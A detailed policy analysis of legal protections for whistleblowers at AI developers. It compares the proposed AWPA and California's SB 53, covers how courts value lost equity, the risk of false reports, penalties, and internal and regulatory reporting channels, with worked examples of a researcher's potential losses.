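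According to Gitau and colleagues, the AWPA would let employees sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of discovering the important facts if that is later, up to a maximum of ten years. This long deadline would help someone who learned years later why their grant had shrunk. It would not speed up the decision, though, and witnesses' memories would fade while the employee waited.

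### Keeping a person in their job

A court can reduce the harm from delay by issuing an injunction that requires the company to keep or reinstate an employee while the case continues. US courts usually require the employee to show that they would suffer irreparable harm without it. Lost pay often doesn't count, because the company can repay it later.

California has made these orders easier to obtain. Under SB 306, a 2017 law, an employee needs to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that unlawful retaliation has occurred (Goodwin, *CA Employer Retaliation Law Altered*, 2017). The court must also consider the chilling effect on other employees, which can support an order.

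SB 53 has similar rules. Covered employees can ask a court for an injunction themselves, and the company cannot suspend it simply by appealing. The company can still discipline or dismiss an employee for conduct unrelated to the claim.

The AWPA has no equivalent. Gitau and colleagues suggest copying another section of California law, under which the state's Labor Commissioner asks the court for an injunction. SB 53 would be a better model because employees can apply for an injunction themselves, without waiting for an agency to act. Congress has already gone further in the Mine Act, which lets a miner who complains of retaliation for raising safety concerns return to work during the case unless the complaint is frivolous.

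Employers object that an injunction can force them to keep employing someone who has behaved badly. CalChamber, which represents California businesses, made this argument against SB 306, which allowed courts to issue injunctions before an investigation was complete. The concern is serious at an AI company if the employee has access to model weights or has been accused of harassing someone they supervise.

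A court could deal with this by preserving the person's employment without restoring all their access. The company would keep paying them, letting their equity vest and sponsoring their visa, but could put them on leave or move them to other work. For the senior researcher in the example, this would preserve about $125,000 in vesting and $33,000 in salary each month. To protect the company if it won, the court could hold the newly vested shares until the case ends.

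A reinstatement order cannot restore a senior researcher's influence. Colleagues may stop confiding in them, and the company may make important decisions in meetings they no longer attend. On the night of his dismissal, Kim asked Musk to reinstate him and received no reply, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. When he sued nine months later, the remedies he listed included damages but not reinstatement. Injunctions are probably most useful in the first few weeks, before the employee has taken another job and the company has filled the post.

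### The risk of false claims

Broad protection could lead employees who expect to lose their jobs to report doubtful dangers. Mechtenberg and colleagues study this incentive with a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment.

The experiment had 600 participants, almost all students at the University of Hamburg. In each round, an employer chose whether to break a rule, which would benefit the employer but harm a third party. An employee who knew what the employer had done chose whether to report, and a prosecutor who did not know chose whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the employee was protected. Some employees were productive, while others produced so little that the employer would gain by replacing them.

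The model predicts that weak employees will always report when a report protects them, even if the employer has done nothing wrong. The participants came fairly close to this:

| Outcome | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees reporting real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Weak employees reporting real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees making false reports | 14% | 38% |
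| Weak employees making false reports | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Reports that concerned real misconduct | 71% | 58% |

Protection led to more true reports, but prosecutors trusted reports less and investigated fewer of them. Combining the averages suggests that the chance of an investigation after real misconduct fell from about 66% to 60% when the employee was productive, and from 75% to 64% when the employee was less productive. The model had predicted that employers with productive employees would misbehave less often, but employers misbehaved as often as before.

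These results are a warning to anyone designing a protection, but the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. A false report there cost the employee nothing and gave them complete protection from dismissal. US law protects only employees who reasonably believe what they report, and the employer can still dismiss them for an independent reason. A senior AI researcher who invented a violation would also risk their reputation in a small field. But they might gain far more from delaying a dismissal than a student playing for an average of €21.

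Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's research on unemployment benefits is more encouraging, since many of the extra complaints seemed justified. But higher benefits make losing a job less costly, whereas a retaliation law makes it harder to dismiss someone, so the two policies don't create the same incentive to file a false report.

In another version of the experiment, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. This led to far fewer false reports and less misconduct than protecting everyone who reported. But it would be a poor policy for AI companies. Employees in the experiment knew whether the employer had broken the rule, while a researcher who sees one suspicious test result may be only 70% sure. Requiring proof would discourage honest people from reporting early, when an investigation could still prevent harm.

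Congress could reduce the incentive for false reports without requiring proof:

- The law could require a report to identify the conduct and the facts behind the employee's belief. A court would then ask whether someone with the same training and information could reasonably have believed it.
- The 90-day presumption could exclude dismissals that the company had already begun, if dated records show this. An employee could still try to prove retaliation without the presumption.
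- Employees could lose protection for reports they knew were false, but not for honest mistakes.
- A court could end an injunction early if new evidence showed that the report had no reasonable basis.

The second change would give companies a reason to put criticism of employees in writing before those employees report a violation. To prevent that, a court could give less weight to records that a manager created outside the normal review process, or after learning that the employee was asking questions about a possible violation.

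## Making the remedy cover lost equity

A researcher who proves retaliation may still recover only a small part of what they lost if the remedy leaves out equity. Whether a court can restore equity depends on which law the researcher sues under, whether the equity had vested, and how the court values it.

### What each law provides

Reinstatement returns a person to their job. Back pay covers what they would have earned up to the judgment or reinstatement, including raises and promotions, minus what they earned elsewhere in the meantime (Zuckerman Law, *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki*). Some laws double back pay. Front pay covers earnings lost after the judgment, usually when returning to the job isn't realistic. "Make whole" relief is broader because it lets a court order whatever would put the person where they would have been without the retaliation.

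| Law | Reinstatement | Back pay | Other relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | Single, with interest | Anything needed to make the employee whole, including special damages and legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank | Yes | Double, with interest | Legal costs |
| California SB 53 | Possibly, through an injunction | Not listed separately | Damages, an injunction and legal fees |
| AWPA as introduced | Yes | Double, with interest | Compensatory damages, legal costs and "any other appropriate remedy" |

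Dodd-Frank, the financial reform law of 2010, limits relief to reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. § 78u-6(h)*, 2020). If a court decided that lost equity wasn't back pay, a researcher might get nothing for it under that law. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't double back pay, but it entitles an employee who wins to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole" (reproduced in OSHA, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*), so a court can award equity without calling it back pay.

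Dodd-Frank also protects fewer people, because it doesn't cover someone who reported only to their manager. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the law's retaliation protection to people who have reported to the SEC, according to the National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post-Digital Realty*.

The AWPA, as the U.S. Senate published it, combines the two approaches by doubling back pay and also providing compensatory damages and other appropriate remedies. A researcher would therefore probably recover the value of lost equity either way, twice if it counts as back pay and once if it does not. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably covers lost vested equity and allows a court to include unvested equity, and they object mainly to the uncertainty.

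Under SB 53, covered employees can sue for damages for any harm they suffer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). That wording seems broad enough to include lost equity, but no reported decision appears to have tested it. Employees can combine these remedies with those under other state laws (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*), so a researcher could also sue under section 1102.5.

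### Whistleblower awards that included stock

Whistleblowers have won compensation for stock before. The decision in *Hagman v. Washington Mutual Bank* (2006), a Labor Department case under Sarbanes-Oxley, allowed the employee to recover the value of stock options, according to Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers.

Sanford Wadler, the former general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, won a larger award. He said the company had dismissed him in 2013 for raising possible bribery in China. In February 2017 a jury awarded him $2.96 million for economic losses and $5 million in punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate the victim. Courthouse News Service reported that Dodd-Frank would double the economic award to $5.92 million. That award combined back pay with stock compensation, according to the ABA Journal's *Jury awards ousted general counsel nearly $8M*, so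 the doubling would cover stock as well as salary.

While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty*, and the appeals court then removed the $2.96 million that the doubling had added, as the ABA Journal's *Former general counsel's award of nearly $8M upheld* describes. Wadler had taken his concerns to the audit committee of the company's board. The case is therefore an example of a court doubling stock, but not of an appeals court approving it.

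He kept about $8 million, including the single payment for lost stock. According to Willkie (2019), that part of the award rested on California law, which lets people sue over some dismissals that violate public policy. An AI researcher in California who was fired for reporting a legal violation might recover lost equity in the same way. A researcher fired for warning about a danger that broke no law would have more trouble, because they would need to identify a public policy that the dismissal violated.

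### Vested options and *Shah v. Skillz*

Gautam Shah joined Skillz, a private mobile gaming company, in 2015 on a salary of $160,000 plus stock options. He later took a temporary $62,000 cut in yearly pay in return for more options. In January 2018 he asked for a promotion and more money. Within a week, the company searched his email, found that he had forwarded a confidential business report to his personal account, and dismissed him for cause. A committee recommended the dismissal without speaking to him.

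In *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), decided by the California Court of Appeal, the company's equity plan gave departing employees three months to exercise their vested options, unless they were dismissed for cause, in which case they lost the options that day. A jury found that the stated cause for dismissing Shah was a pretext, and Shah ended up with $6.69 million.

Shah lost his retaliation claim, which alleged that Skillz dismissed him for asserting his right to the options. Both sides accepted that this claim depended on the options being "wages" under California's Labor Code. The court held that they weren't, because an option is a right to buy shares and not a fixed or ascertainable amount of money. He could still recover the value of the options for breach of contract, but not punitive damages or his lawyers' fees.

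Gitau and colleagues cite the decision as a sign that the law on equity is unsettled, but the decision matters less to a whistleblower than that suggests. A researcher dismissed for reporting a false safety summary has a retaliation claim whether or not options are wages, and "back pay" in a federal law needn't mean the same as "wages" in a state code. A company could still cite the decision to argue that options aren't pay, which would add another issue to litigate.

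The facts of Shah's case may be a more useful warning than the ruling. A researcher who emails themselves a test record before going to a regulator gives the company a similar reason to dismiss them for cause. If their equity plan resembles Skillz's, they could lose equity that vested years ago. Getting it back could take a long time, as the appeals court decided Shah's case more than six years after his dismissal.

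### Unvested shares and forfeiture clauses

California generally lets a company keep unvested shares when an employee resigns. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), which the California Court of Appeal discusses in *Shah*, an employee chose to take part of his pay in restricted stock that vested after two years. He left before the stock vested and lost it. The California Supreme Court held that Citigroup owed him no wages, because he had agreed to the vesting terms and hadn't met them.

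*Schachter* covers resignation and dismissal for cause, so it doesn't decide what happens when an employer unlawfully dismisses someone before their shares vest. A researcher in that position could accept that the vesting schedule was valid and argue that they would have met it if the company hadn't retaliated. The same reasoning supports an award of lost salary. But they would have to persuade the court that they would have stayed until the shares vested.

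*Schachter* also treated restricted stock as wages, which Citigroup hadn't disputed. The distinction from options matters because California forbids employers to take back wages they have paid. The court in *Shah* reasoned that a company issues restricted stock immediately and that its value can be determined. The RSUs and profit units that AI companies have used don't fit neatly into either category, because the company doesn't issue a share at the outset and a private company's shares have no public price. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether they are wages before the company delivers the shares.

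Delaware law often governs equity plans, even for staff who work in California, and Delaware's courts have become more willing to enforce forfeiture clauses. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors, without asking whether the restriction was reasonable. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, it applied the same approach to an employee's stock units. California courts are much less willing to enforce terms that penalise people for joining a competitor.

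Neither Delaware case involved a whistleblower, and a court in either state would probably refuse to enforce a clause that cancelled equity because someone had contacted a regulator. A vaguer clause, such as one that lets a company cancel equity for conduct "injurious" to it, is more dangerous because the company can call a researcher's report a breach of confidentiality and leave the researcher to prove otherwise.

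In California, workers can recover vested equity that an employer wrongly withheld, at least through a contract claim. California does not treat stock options as wages. It is still an open question whether double back pay includes unvested equity.

### Valuing shares that have no market price

Skillz's expert put Shah's loss at $41,032. The expert used a 409A valuation, an appraisal of the shares for tax purposes, which tends to be low because a lower value reduces taxable income. Skillz went public almost three years after it dismissed Shah. Its expert also calculated the loss using the share price after the lock-up ended, and the result was about $6.69 million, 163 times as much.

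Courts normally measure damages for breach of contract as of the day of the breach, on the theory that the injured person could buy replacement shares then. Shah couldn't, because there was no readily available market for Skillz shares. The court therefore used the average price over roughly three months after the lock-up ended, when he would first have been free to sell everything. It warned that using the date of breach, as Skillz proposed, would let private companies take options from dismissed staff "with relative impunity" until they went public.

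Delaware courts can be more generous, often valuing shares at the highest price they reached while the owner could have sold them. In *Comrie v. Enterasys Networks* (2003), that was the highest price in the 90 days after the employees could have exercised their options. Nobody can know when they would have sold, and the courts hold that the party who broke the contract should bear that uncertainty. Someone selling at a random time would usually get less than the peak price, so this method will often pay more than the person lost.

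AI companies' shares are easier to value than those of an ordinary start-up because regular tender offers set a price. But a company could also use those offers to argue for a smaller award. OpenAI's valuation rose about sixfold between mid-2024 and October 2025, so a court that assumed a researcher would have sold at the first opportunity might award only a sixth of the later value. Skillz lost a similar argument on appeal, partly because it hadn't raised the point at trial or shown that a former employee could have joined its private share sales.

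The researcher's past behaviour would then be important evidence. Someone who had sold the maximum in every tender offer would struggle to show that they would have held their shares for three more years. Someone who had never sold would have a better case, especially if they had written down their plans before the price rose.

A blocked sale causes a different problem, because the researcher keeps the shares. In *Duncan v. TheraTx* (2001), the Delaware Supreme Court used the highest-price method to compensate shareholders whom a company had wrongly stopped from selling. That method works when the price later falls. But if a researcher can't sell at $210 and the price rises to $400, they may have no measurable loss, even though they needed the money to pay rent or a lawyer. A court order letting them join the sale would help much more than damages two years later.

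The report can also lower the share price. If news that a company hid a failed weapons test halves its value, the shares the researcher lost are worth half as much too. Retaliation didn't cause that drop, so even a generous award normally wouldn't cover it.

### How much the example researcher could recover

Suppose a senior researcher earns $400,000 a year and has $6 million in equity vesting evenly over four years. The company dismisses them at the start of that period, and they win a retaliation case two years later. If they had kept the job and the share price hadn't changed, they would have earned $800,000 in salary by then, and $3 million of their equity would have vested.

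They also have to subtract what they earned elsewhere. As in the earlier example, they find a job after six months at the same salary, with a new grant worth 60% of the old one, or $3.6 million over four years. By the time of the judgment, they have received $0.6 million in salary and $1.35 million in equity from the new employer.

| After two years | Salary only | Salary and equity |
|---|---|---|
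| Gross back pay | $0.80m | $3.80m |
| Gross back pay, doubled | $1.60m | $7.60m |
| Interim earnings | $0.60m | $1.95m |
| Back pay after deducting them | $0.20m | $1.85m |
| The same, doubled | $0.40m | $3.70m |
| Expected award with a 50% chance of winning | $0.20m | $1.85m |

Subtracting interim earnings halves the headline figure of $7.6 million. This assumes that a court would deduct the earnings before doubling the back pay. The AWPA doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which most naturally means the amount left after the deduction. If a court doubled first and deducted afterwards, the award with equity would be $5.65 million.

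A court could also mistakenly leave lost equity out of back pay but count the new employer's equity as interim earnings. It would then set $1.95 million in interim earnings against $0.8 million in lost salary and award the researcher no back pay. Congress could prevent this by requiring courts to compare salary with salary and equity with equity.

If the researcher has a 50% chance of winning, doubling makes the expected award $1.85 million, exactly what they have lost by the time of the judgment. This is a good argument for doubling. If the award only matched the loss, someone deciding whether to report would still face an expected loss, because they might lose the case.

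Back pay doesn't cover the other $3 million of the original grant, which would have vested in the two years after the judgment. Reinstatement "with the same seniority status" might restore the vesting schedule, but after two years away the researcher may not want to return, and the company could make the job so unpleasant that they leave before the shares vest.

If they stay in the new job, they will receive $1.8 million of equity over those two years, so their remaining loss is $1.2 million. A court could award this as front pay, though it would probably reduce the amount to reflect the chance that they would have left the old job anyway. The AWPA doesn't mention front pay, but its phrase "any other appropriate remedy" should cover it.

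Because only back pay doubles, a longer case produces a larger award. Gross double back pay would be $3.8 million after one year and $15.2 million after four. This usefully gives companies a reason to settle early, but it also gives a researcher with a strong case a reason not to hurry. Awarding future equity as front pay, without doubling it, would reduce but not eliminate the difference between awards in quick and slow cases.

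### Naming equity in back pay

Gitau and colleagues would add a few words to the AWPA so that double back pay includes "equity or equity-like compensation". The next table compares this with other possible awards. The researcher's full loss is $3.05 million, including $1.2 million lost after the judgment. The last column shows the expected cost to a company facing a weak claim, before legal fees.

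| What a winning researcher receives | Award | Expected award at 50% | Company's expected cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double back pay on salary only | $0.40m | $0.20m | $0.08m |
| The same, plus lost equity once as damages | $2.05m | $1.03m | $0.41m |
| Double back pay including equity | $3.70m | $1.85m | $0.74m |
| The same, plus front pay for later equity | $4.90m | $2.45m | $0.98m |
| Double back pay including equity, plus accelerated vesting | $6.70m | $3.35m | $1.34m |

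The amendment raises the expected award from $0.2 million to $1.85 million for a researcher who fears that a court will ignore equity, and by about $0.8 million for one who already expects a court to award equity once as damages. Much of the benefit is that a lawyer could tell researchers clearly, before they report, whether the remedy covers lost equity.

Gitau and colleagues argue that a remedy covering 20 to 30% of the harm is inadequate. That range fits the senior researcher, whose salary is 21% of gross pay, but not the typical Anthropic engineer in the pay figures they cite, who receives roughly half of their pay in salary and other cash. The amendment would help both, but mostly people with unusually large equity grants.

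They also argue that including equity would make retaliation expensive, since a $600,000 payout is negligible to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But $3.7 million is only about 0.06% of that amount, so the amendment would probably do little to deter a leading developer. Its main effect would be to increase what the researcher can recover.

The proposed wording covers equity "otherwise owed", but a company could argue that it never owed shares that hadn't vested when it dismissed the employee. Adding "including equity that would have vested but for the retaliation" would answer that argument. The bill should also specify the date courts should use to price the shares, or companies and employees will argue over it.

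The most serious objection to doubling is that it could produce a windfall. If the share price tripled before the researcher's shares vested, the $3 million in lost equity would become $9 million, and doubling would make it $18 million before deductions. A colleague who had kept their job would have $9 million. Congress could instead double only the shares' value on the day of the dismissal and add later growth once, which would give $12 million. This would still compensate a researcher who wins for the risk of losing the case, without doubling a price rise unrelated to the retaliation.

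Larger awards also make weak claims more valuable. A company that thought an employee had a 20% chance of winning would expect to lose $0.08 million if double back pay covered only salary, but $0.74 million if it included equity. In the second case, it might pay several hundred thousand dollars to settle a claim it thinks is wrong. Orrick's *Why Securities Lawyers Are the New Employment Lawyers* (2018) similarly warned, from the companies' side, that doubling, legal fees and punitive damages can multiply the cost of a retaliation claim. Leaving equity out would reduce this problem, but it would also underpay people with strong claims.

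### Naming forfeiture and blocked sales as retaliation

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence that expressly names equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. Without it, a court might decide that the AWPA's general ban on retaliation doesn't cover cancelled shares or blocked sales, or might call the loss speculative because the company is private.

This change would most help people with large vested holdings they haven't been able to sell. It would only slightly reduce the expected loss of the senior researcher in the example. But for someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought his OpenAI equity was most of his family's wealth, a clear rule on vested equity could matter more than any increase in back pay.

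The rule would place little burden on an honest company, which would have to give up discretion over who can sell, or at least record why it excluded someone. A company could still cancel equity when an employee steals model weights or commits fraud, because the AWPA already lets it win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the report.

To make the rule useful, Congress should also specify what a court can order, such as restoring cancelled units, banning a forced buyback, or letting the researcher sell in the next tender offer for at least the price they missed. These orders would avoid many disputes over what the equity is worth. They would also help when the share price has risen since a blocked sale, because damages may then be close to zero.

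### Accelerated vesting

Under accelerated vesting, shares that would have vested later vest at once. Gitau and colleagues suggest it as a form of front pay that, like the SEC's reward programme, would encourage people to report, but their draft amendment doesn't include it. The senior researcher would receive the remaining $3 million at the judgment without working for it, and would also keep the equity from their new job.

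This is the only award in the table whose expected value is higher than the researcher's full loss. It is also simple, because the company hands over shares and the court doesn't need to decide what they are worth or how long the researcher would have stayed. If the company is private, however, the researcher would also need a right to sell the shares, because US tax on stock units is usually due when the company delivers them.

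An award this large is hard to justify as compensation, because a winner would receive $6.7 million for a loss of $3.05 million. Someone already planning to leave would do particularly well, because a successful retaliation claim would deliver shares they would forfeit by resigning. The larger the unvested grant, the stronger the incentive to provoke a dismissal with a doubtful report, and the more a company might pay to settle.

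A limited version would avoid most of this. A court could accelerate vesting only when reinstatement wasn't practical, and only up to the equity the new job didn't replace. In the example, that would be $1.2 million instead of $3 million. If Congress wants to reward people for reporting, it could do so openly, with a payment based on what the report achieved rather than on how many shares the reporter held.

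### Civil and criminal penalties

Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000. They note that AI companies often have annual revenue above $5 billion. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, more than 13 times what the researcher would receive if double back pay included equity.

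The researcher wouldn't receive this money. A penalty helps them only if it makes the company less likely to retaliate, and nobody has measured how well a fine of this size would deter retaliation. The findings of Johnson and colleagues on strong penalties, described earlier, give some reason for optimism. But a researcher who thinks the Labor Department would never impose the maximum has little reason to feel safer.

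California's existing penalties offer less. Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig. But the penalty seems aimed at breaches of the act's transparency and reporting duties, and may not cover a company that punishes an employee.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how serious a case is. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the maximum for a single dismissal there could be $3.5 billion. A small developer that did the same thing might owe a few thousand dollars. It is also unclear from the draft whether dismissing someone and then cancelling their shares would count as one violation or two.

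The pressure to settle would be much greater than with any of the awards in the table. A 20% chance of a $50 million fine has an expected cost of $10 million, and a company might pay much of that to persuade an employee to withdraw a weak complaint before the department ruled on it. The department would be unlikely to impose the maximum in a borderline case, but a cautious company would plan for it.

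A penalty tied to the equity at stake would be easier to justify. Congress could cap it at three times the value of the shares that a company unlawfully cancelled, threatened or kept out of a sale. The maximum for cancelling the senior researcher's $4 million in vested shares would be $12 million. The maximum could reach billions for a company that threatened hundreds of people's equity through a standard contract, so the Labor Department would need discretion to impose much less. A fixed maximum would be enough for a dismissal that didn't involve equity.

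Gitau and colleagues also propose criminal penalties for managers who retaliate knowingly, willfully and with intent. The maximum would be one year in prison, or five if the person they punished had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Federal law already punishes retaliation with up to ten years in prison, but only when the victim gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. California and Oklahoma have their own criminal provisions.

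Personal liability could influence a manager who would not notice a fine paid by the company. Gitau and colleagues expect it to work mainly as a threat, with few prosecutions. That seems realistic, because a prosecutor would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and senior dismissals often have several plausible motives. The threat might also make managers afraid to dismiss a poor performer who had once reported a danger. Limiting the offence to clear acts, such as forging a bad performance record or threatening someone's vested shares to stop a report, would reduce that risk and give prosecutors cases they could prove.

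## Confidential channels, rewards and legal aid

Confidential channels are meant to keep a company from learning who made a report, so that it can't single out the researcher for making it. If the company does find out, rewards and legal aid can offset some of the researcher's loss. These tools could help people who doubt they would win a retaliation case.

### The internal channel that SB 53 requires

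SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. According to LawAI, these employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the act's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Other employees can probably use it too, but only to report violations of the law. The company must update whoever made the report every month and its board every quarter. Illinois's SB 315 requires a similar channel and has similar protections against retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

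The quarterly updates make it harder for a manager to suppress a report, but a company could release a dangerous model before the next update is due.

SB 53 also doesn't protect everyone who may use the channel. Researchers need only good faith to use it, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. A researcher with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them. Even when retaliation is illegal, California's Labor Commissioner can fine the company at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a large developer. The fine is in addition to anything the researcher wins in court.

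### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". Leaving a failed weapons test out of a summary sent to California would probably be misconduct, because it breaks the law. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, investigate it and provide an update within 30 days. In some cases, it may also contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

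Releasing the model with poor safeguards would more likely count as an AI safety concern. OpenAI's Compliance team reviews such concerns with experts and can pass them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The company says this review is not a formal investigation, because the aim is to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. That is a sensible way to handle a scientific disagreement, but it is less useful to a researcher who thinks the right people had the information and made a reckless decision anyway.

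AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on an earlier version of the policy. OpenAI also appears to let all staff use its anonymous line for SB 53 concerns, which is more than the law requires. But the policy does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, and it gives staff no stated right of appeal. OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy.

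Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* but not other violations of law. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A researcher who thinks the company's leaders jointly approved a breach would therefore be reporting it to one of them.

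The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 measures. These are the results for the five highest-scoring companies in July 2026:

| Company | Average | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Checks on the system | AI-specific rules | Whistleblowing policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | In part |
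| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | No |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | No |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Mistral and Alibaba scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score may partly reflect secrecy. Google scored high because it answered the institute's survey, but outsiders can't check those answers against a published policy.

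The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way contact, although it says in its policy that its Integrity Line lets staff exchange messages with Compliance anonymously. Full marks on that measure would raise its average to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI could not find one in the policy. That disagreement matters more than the average to a researcher who wants to report an executive.

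AIWI's *AI Companies* compares six developers only on how open they are about whistleblowing. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its full policy, and Level 2 by also publishing results, such as how many people reported and whether they suffered retaliation. The page lists only OpenAI at Level 1, but it seems out of date on Anthropic, since an AIWI article counted Anthropic's partial policy in December 2025. None of the six is at Level 2, although a 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics.

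### Whether staff trust the channels

Readers may learn little from a company's policy score about how it treats critics. Meta scored 4.7, but it has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. According to the Future of Life Institute, she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Current employees may learn more from her case than from any policy.

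In the interviews with insiders mentioned earlier, AIWI found that many did not know or understand their company's system, and some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or might even be a trap. One former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took training on the whistleblowing process. If so, even learning how to report could attract attention.

According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, some companies have published their policies, but one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to do so. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company.

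Staff have some reason to be wary of reporting internally. AIWI says that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, and that people who do so account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. If both figures described the same group, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of others, but the groups differ, so the real ratio could be much lower or higher. A higher rate for internal reporters is still plausible, because a manager has to know about a report to retaliate over it.

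Publishing results would be the most useful next step. If a company disclosed that 30 people had used its channel, that it had confirmed eight of their concerns, and that 27 of the 30 people still worked there a year later, staff would have some reason to trust the channel. A small company could make it harder to work out who had reported by publishing combined totals for several years.

### Reporting to a regulator

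A researcher who doesn't trust the company can go to the authorities. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority. But when a danger involves no violation of the law, there may be no such authority. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that an agency able to act on reports is as important as the protections themselves.

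In late November 2025, the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, launched a whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can send documents and write in any official EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. The Commission also has a complaints form that requires names and contact details, so a researcher who used it by mistake would lose their anonymity.

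The Commission's description doesn't limit the tool to people working in Europe, so a researcher in California could probably use it to report a breach of the AI Act. They might have little protection if the company found out, because California's section 1102.5 probably wouldn't protect them for reporting a breach of European law alone.

### Why anonymity protects senior people less

OpenAI says it cannot use its Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. But whoever reads the report may be able to identify the reporter from its content. If only four people attended the meeting where leaders decided to omit a test result, a detailed account of the meeting must have come from one of them or from someone they told. Suspicion will probably fall on whoever objected at the time.

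Suppose a company that knew who had reported would retaliate half the time. If it doesn't know, it is just as likely to retaliate, but picks someone at random from those who had seen the evidence. The senior researcher in the worked example would lose $3.0 million from retaliation, so their expected loss depends on how many people that is:

- With 40 possible sources, their risk is 1.25% and their expected loss is $37,500.
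- With four, their risk is 12.5% and their expected loss is $375,000.
- If they are the only possible source, their expected loss is the full $1.5 million.

The junior colleague, who would lose $285,000, has an expected loss of only about $3,600 if they report something that 40 people have seen. An anonymous channel could therefore reduce the expected loss for both of them but make the gap between them much wider. This depends on who has seen the evidence, because a junior evaluator who ran a test alone would be just as easy to identify as an executive.

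In the model, the other three people in the meeting also face a 12.5% risk each, although they reported nothing. A researcher who cares about their colleagues may stay silent for that reason.

Companies can also use internal records to narrow down who leaked information. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal records and find out which employees had access to the information. A company has good reasons to investigate the theft of secrets, but it could use the same tool to identify someone who had made a protected report.

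### Making a reporter harder to identify

One approach is to combine reports. Psst.org, a non-profit that supports technology workers, runs a service called The Safe, where workers can leave their concerns. The service may match these with other workers' concerns for a joint disclosure. An evaluator and an adviser, for example, could together produce a report that neither could have written alone, which would make its sources harder to trace. Their accounts would also support each other, giving a regulator more reason to act.

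Pooling works less well when few people know about the problem. If each of three other witnesses has a 20% chance of filing a concern, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. With 39 other witnesses, at least one almost certainly will. A researcher who is one of four could wait months for a match that never comes, so they need a deadline after which they will report alone or drop the matter. This possible delay makes pooling a poor choice when the danger is urgent.

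A researcher may also want to know whether a concern is serious before making a report that could identify them. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. For example, a researcher could ask a biologist what kind of help would make a novice substantially more dangerous, without describing the company's failed test. The question must be general enough not to reveal the test, which may make the answer less useful. If a question can't avoid confidential details, a lawyer may be able to consult an expert under legal privilege, as AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* explains.

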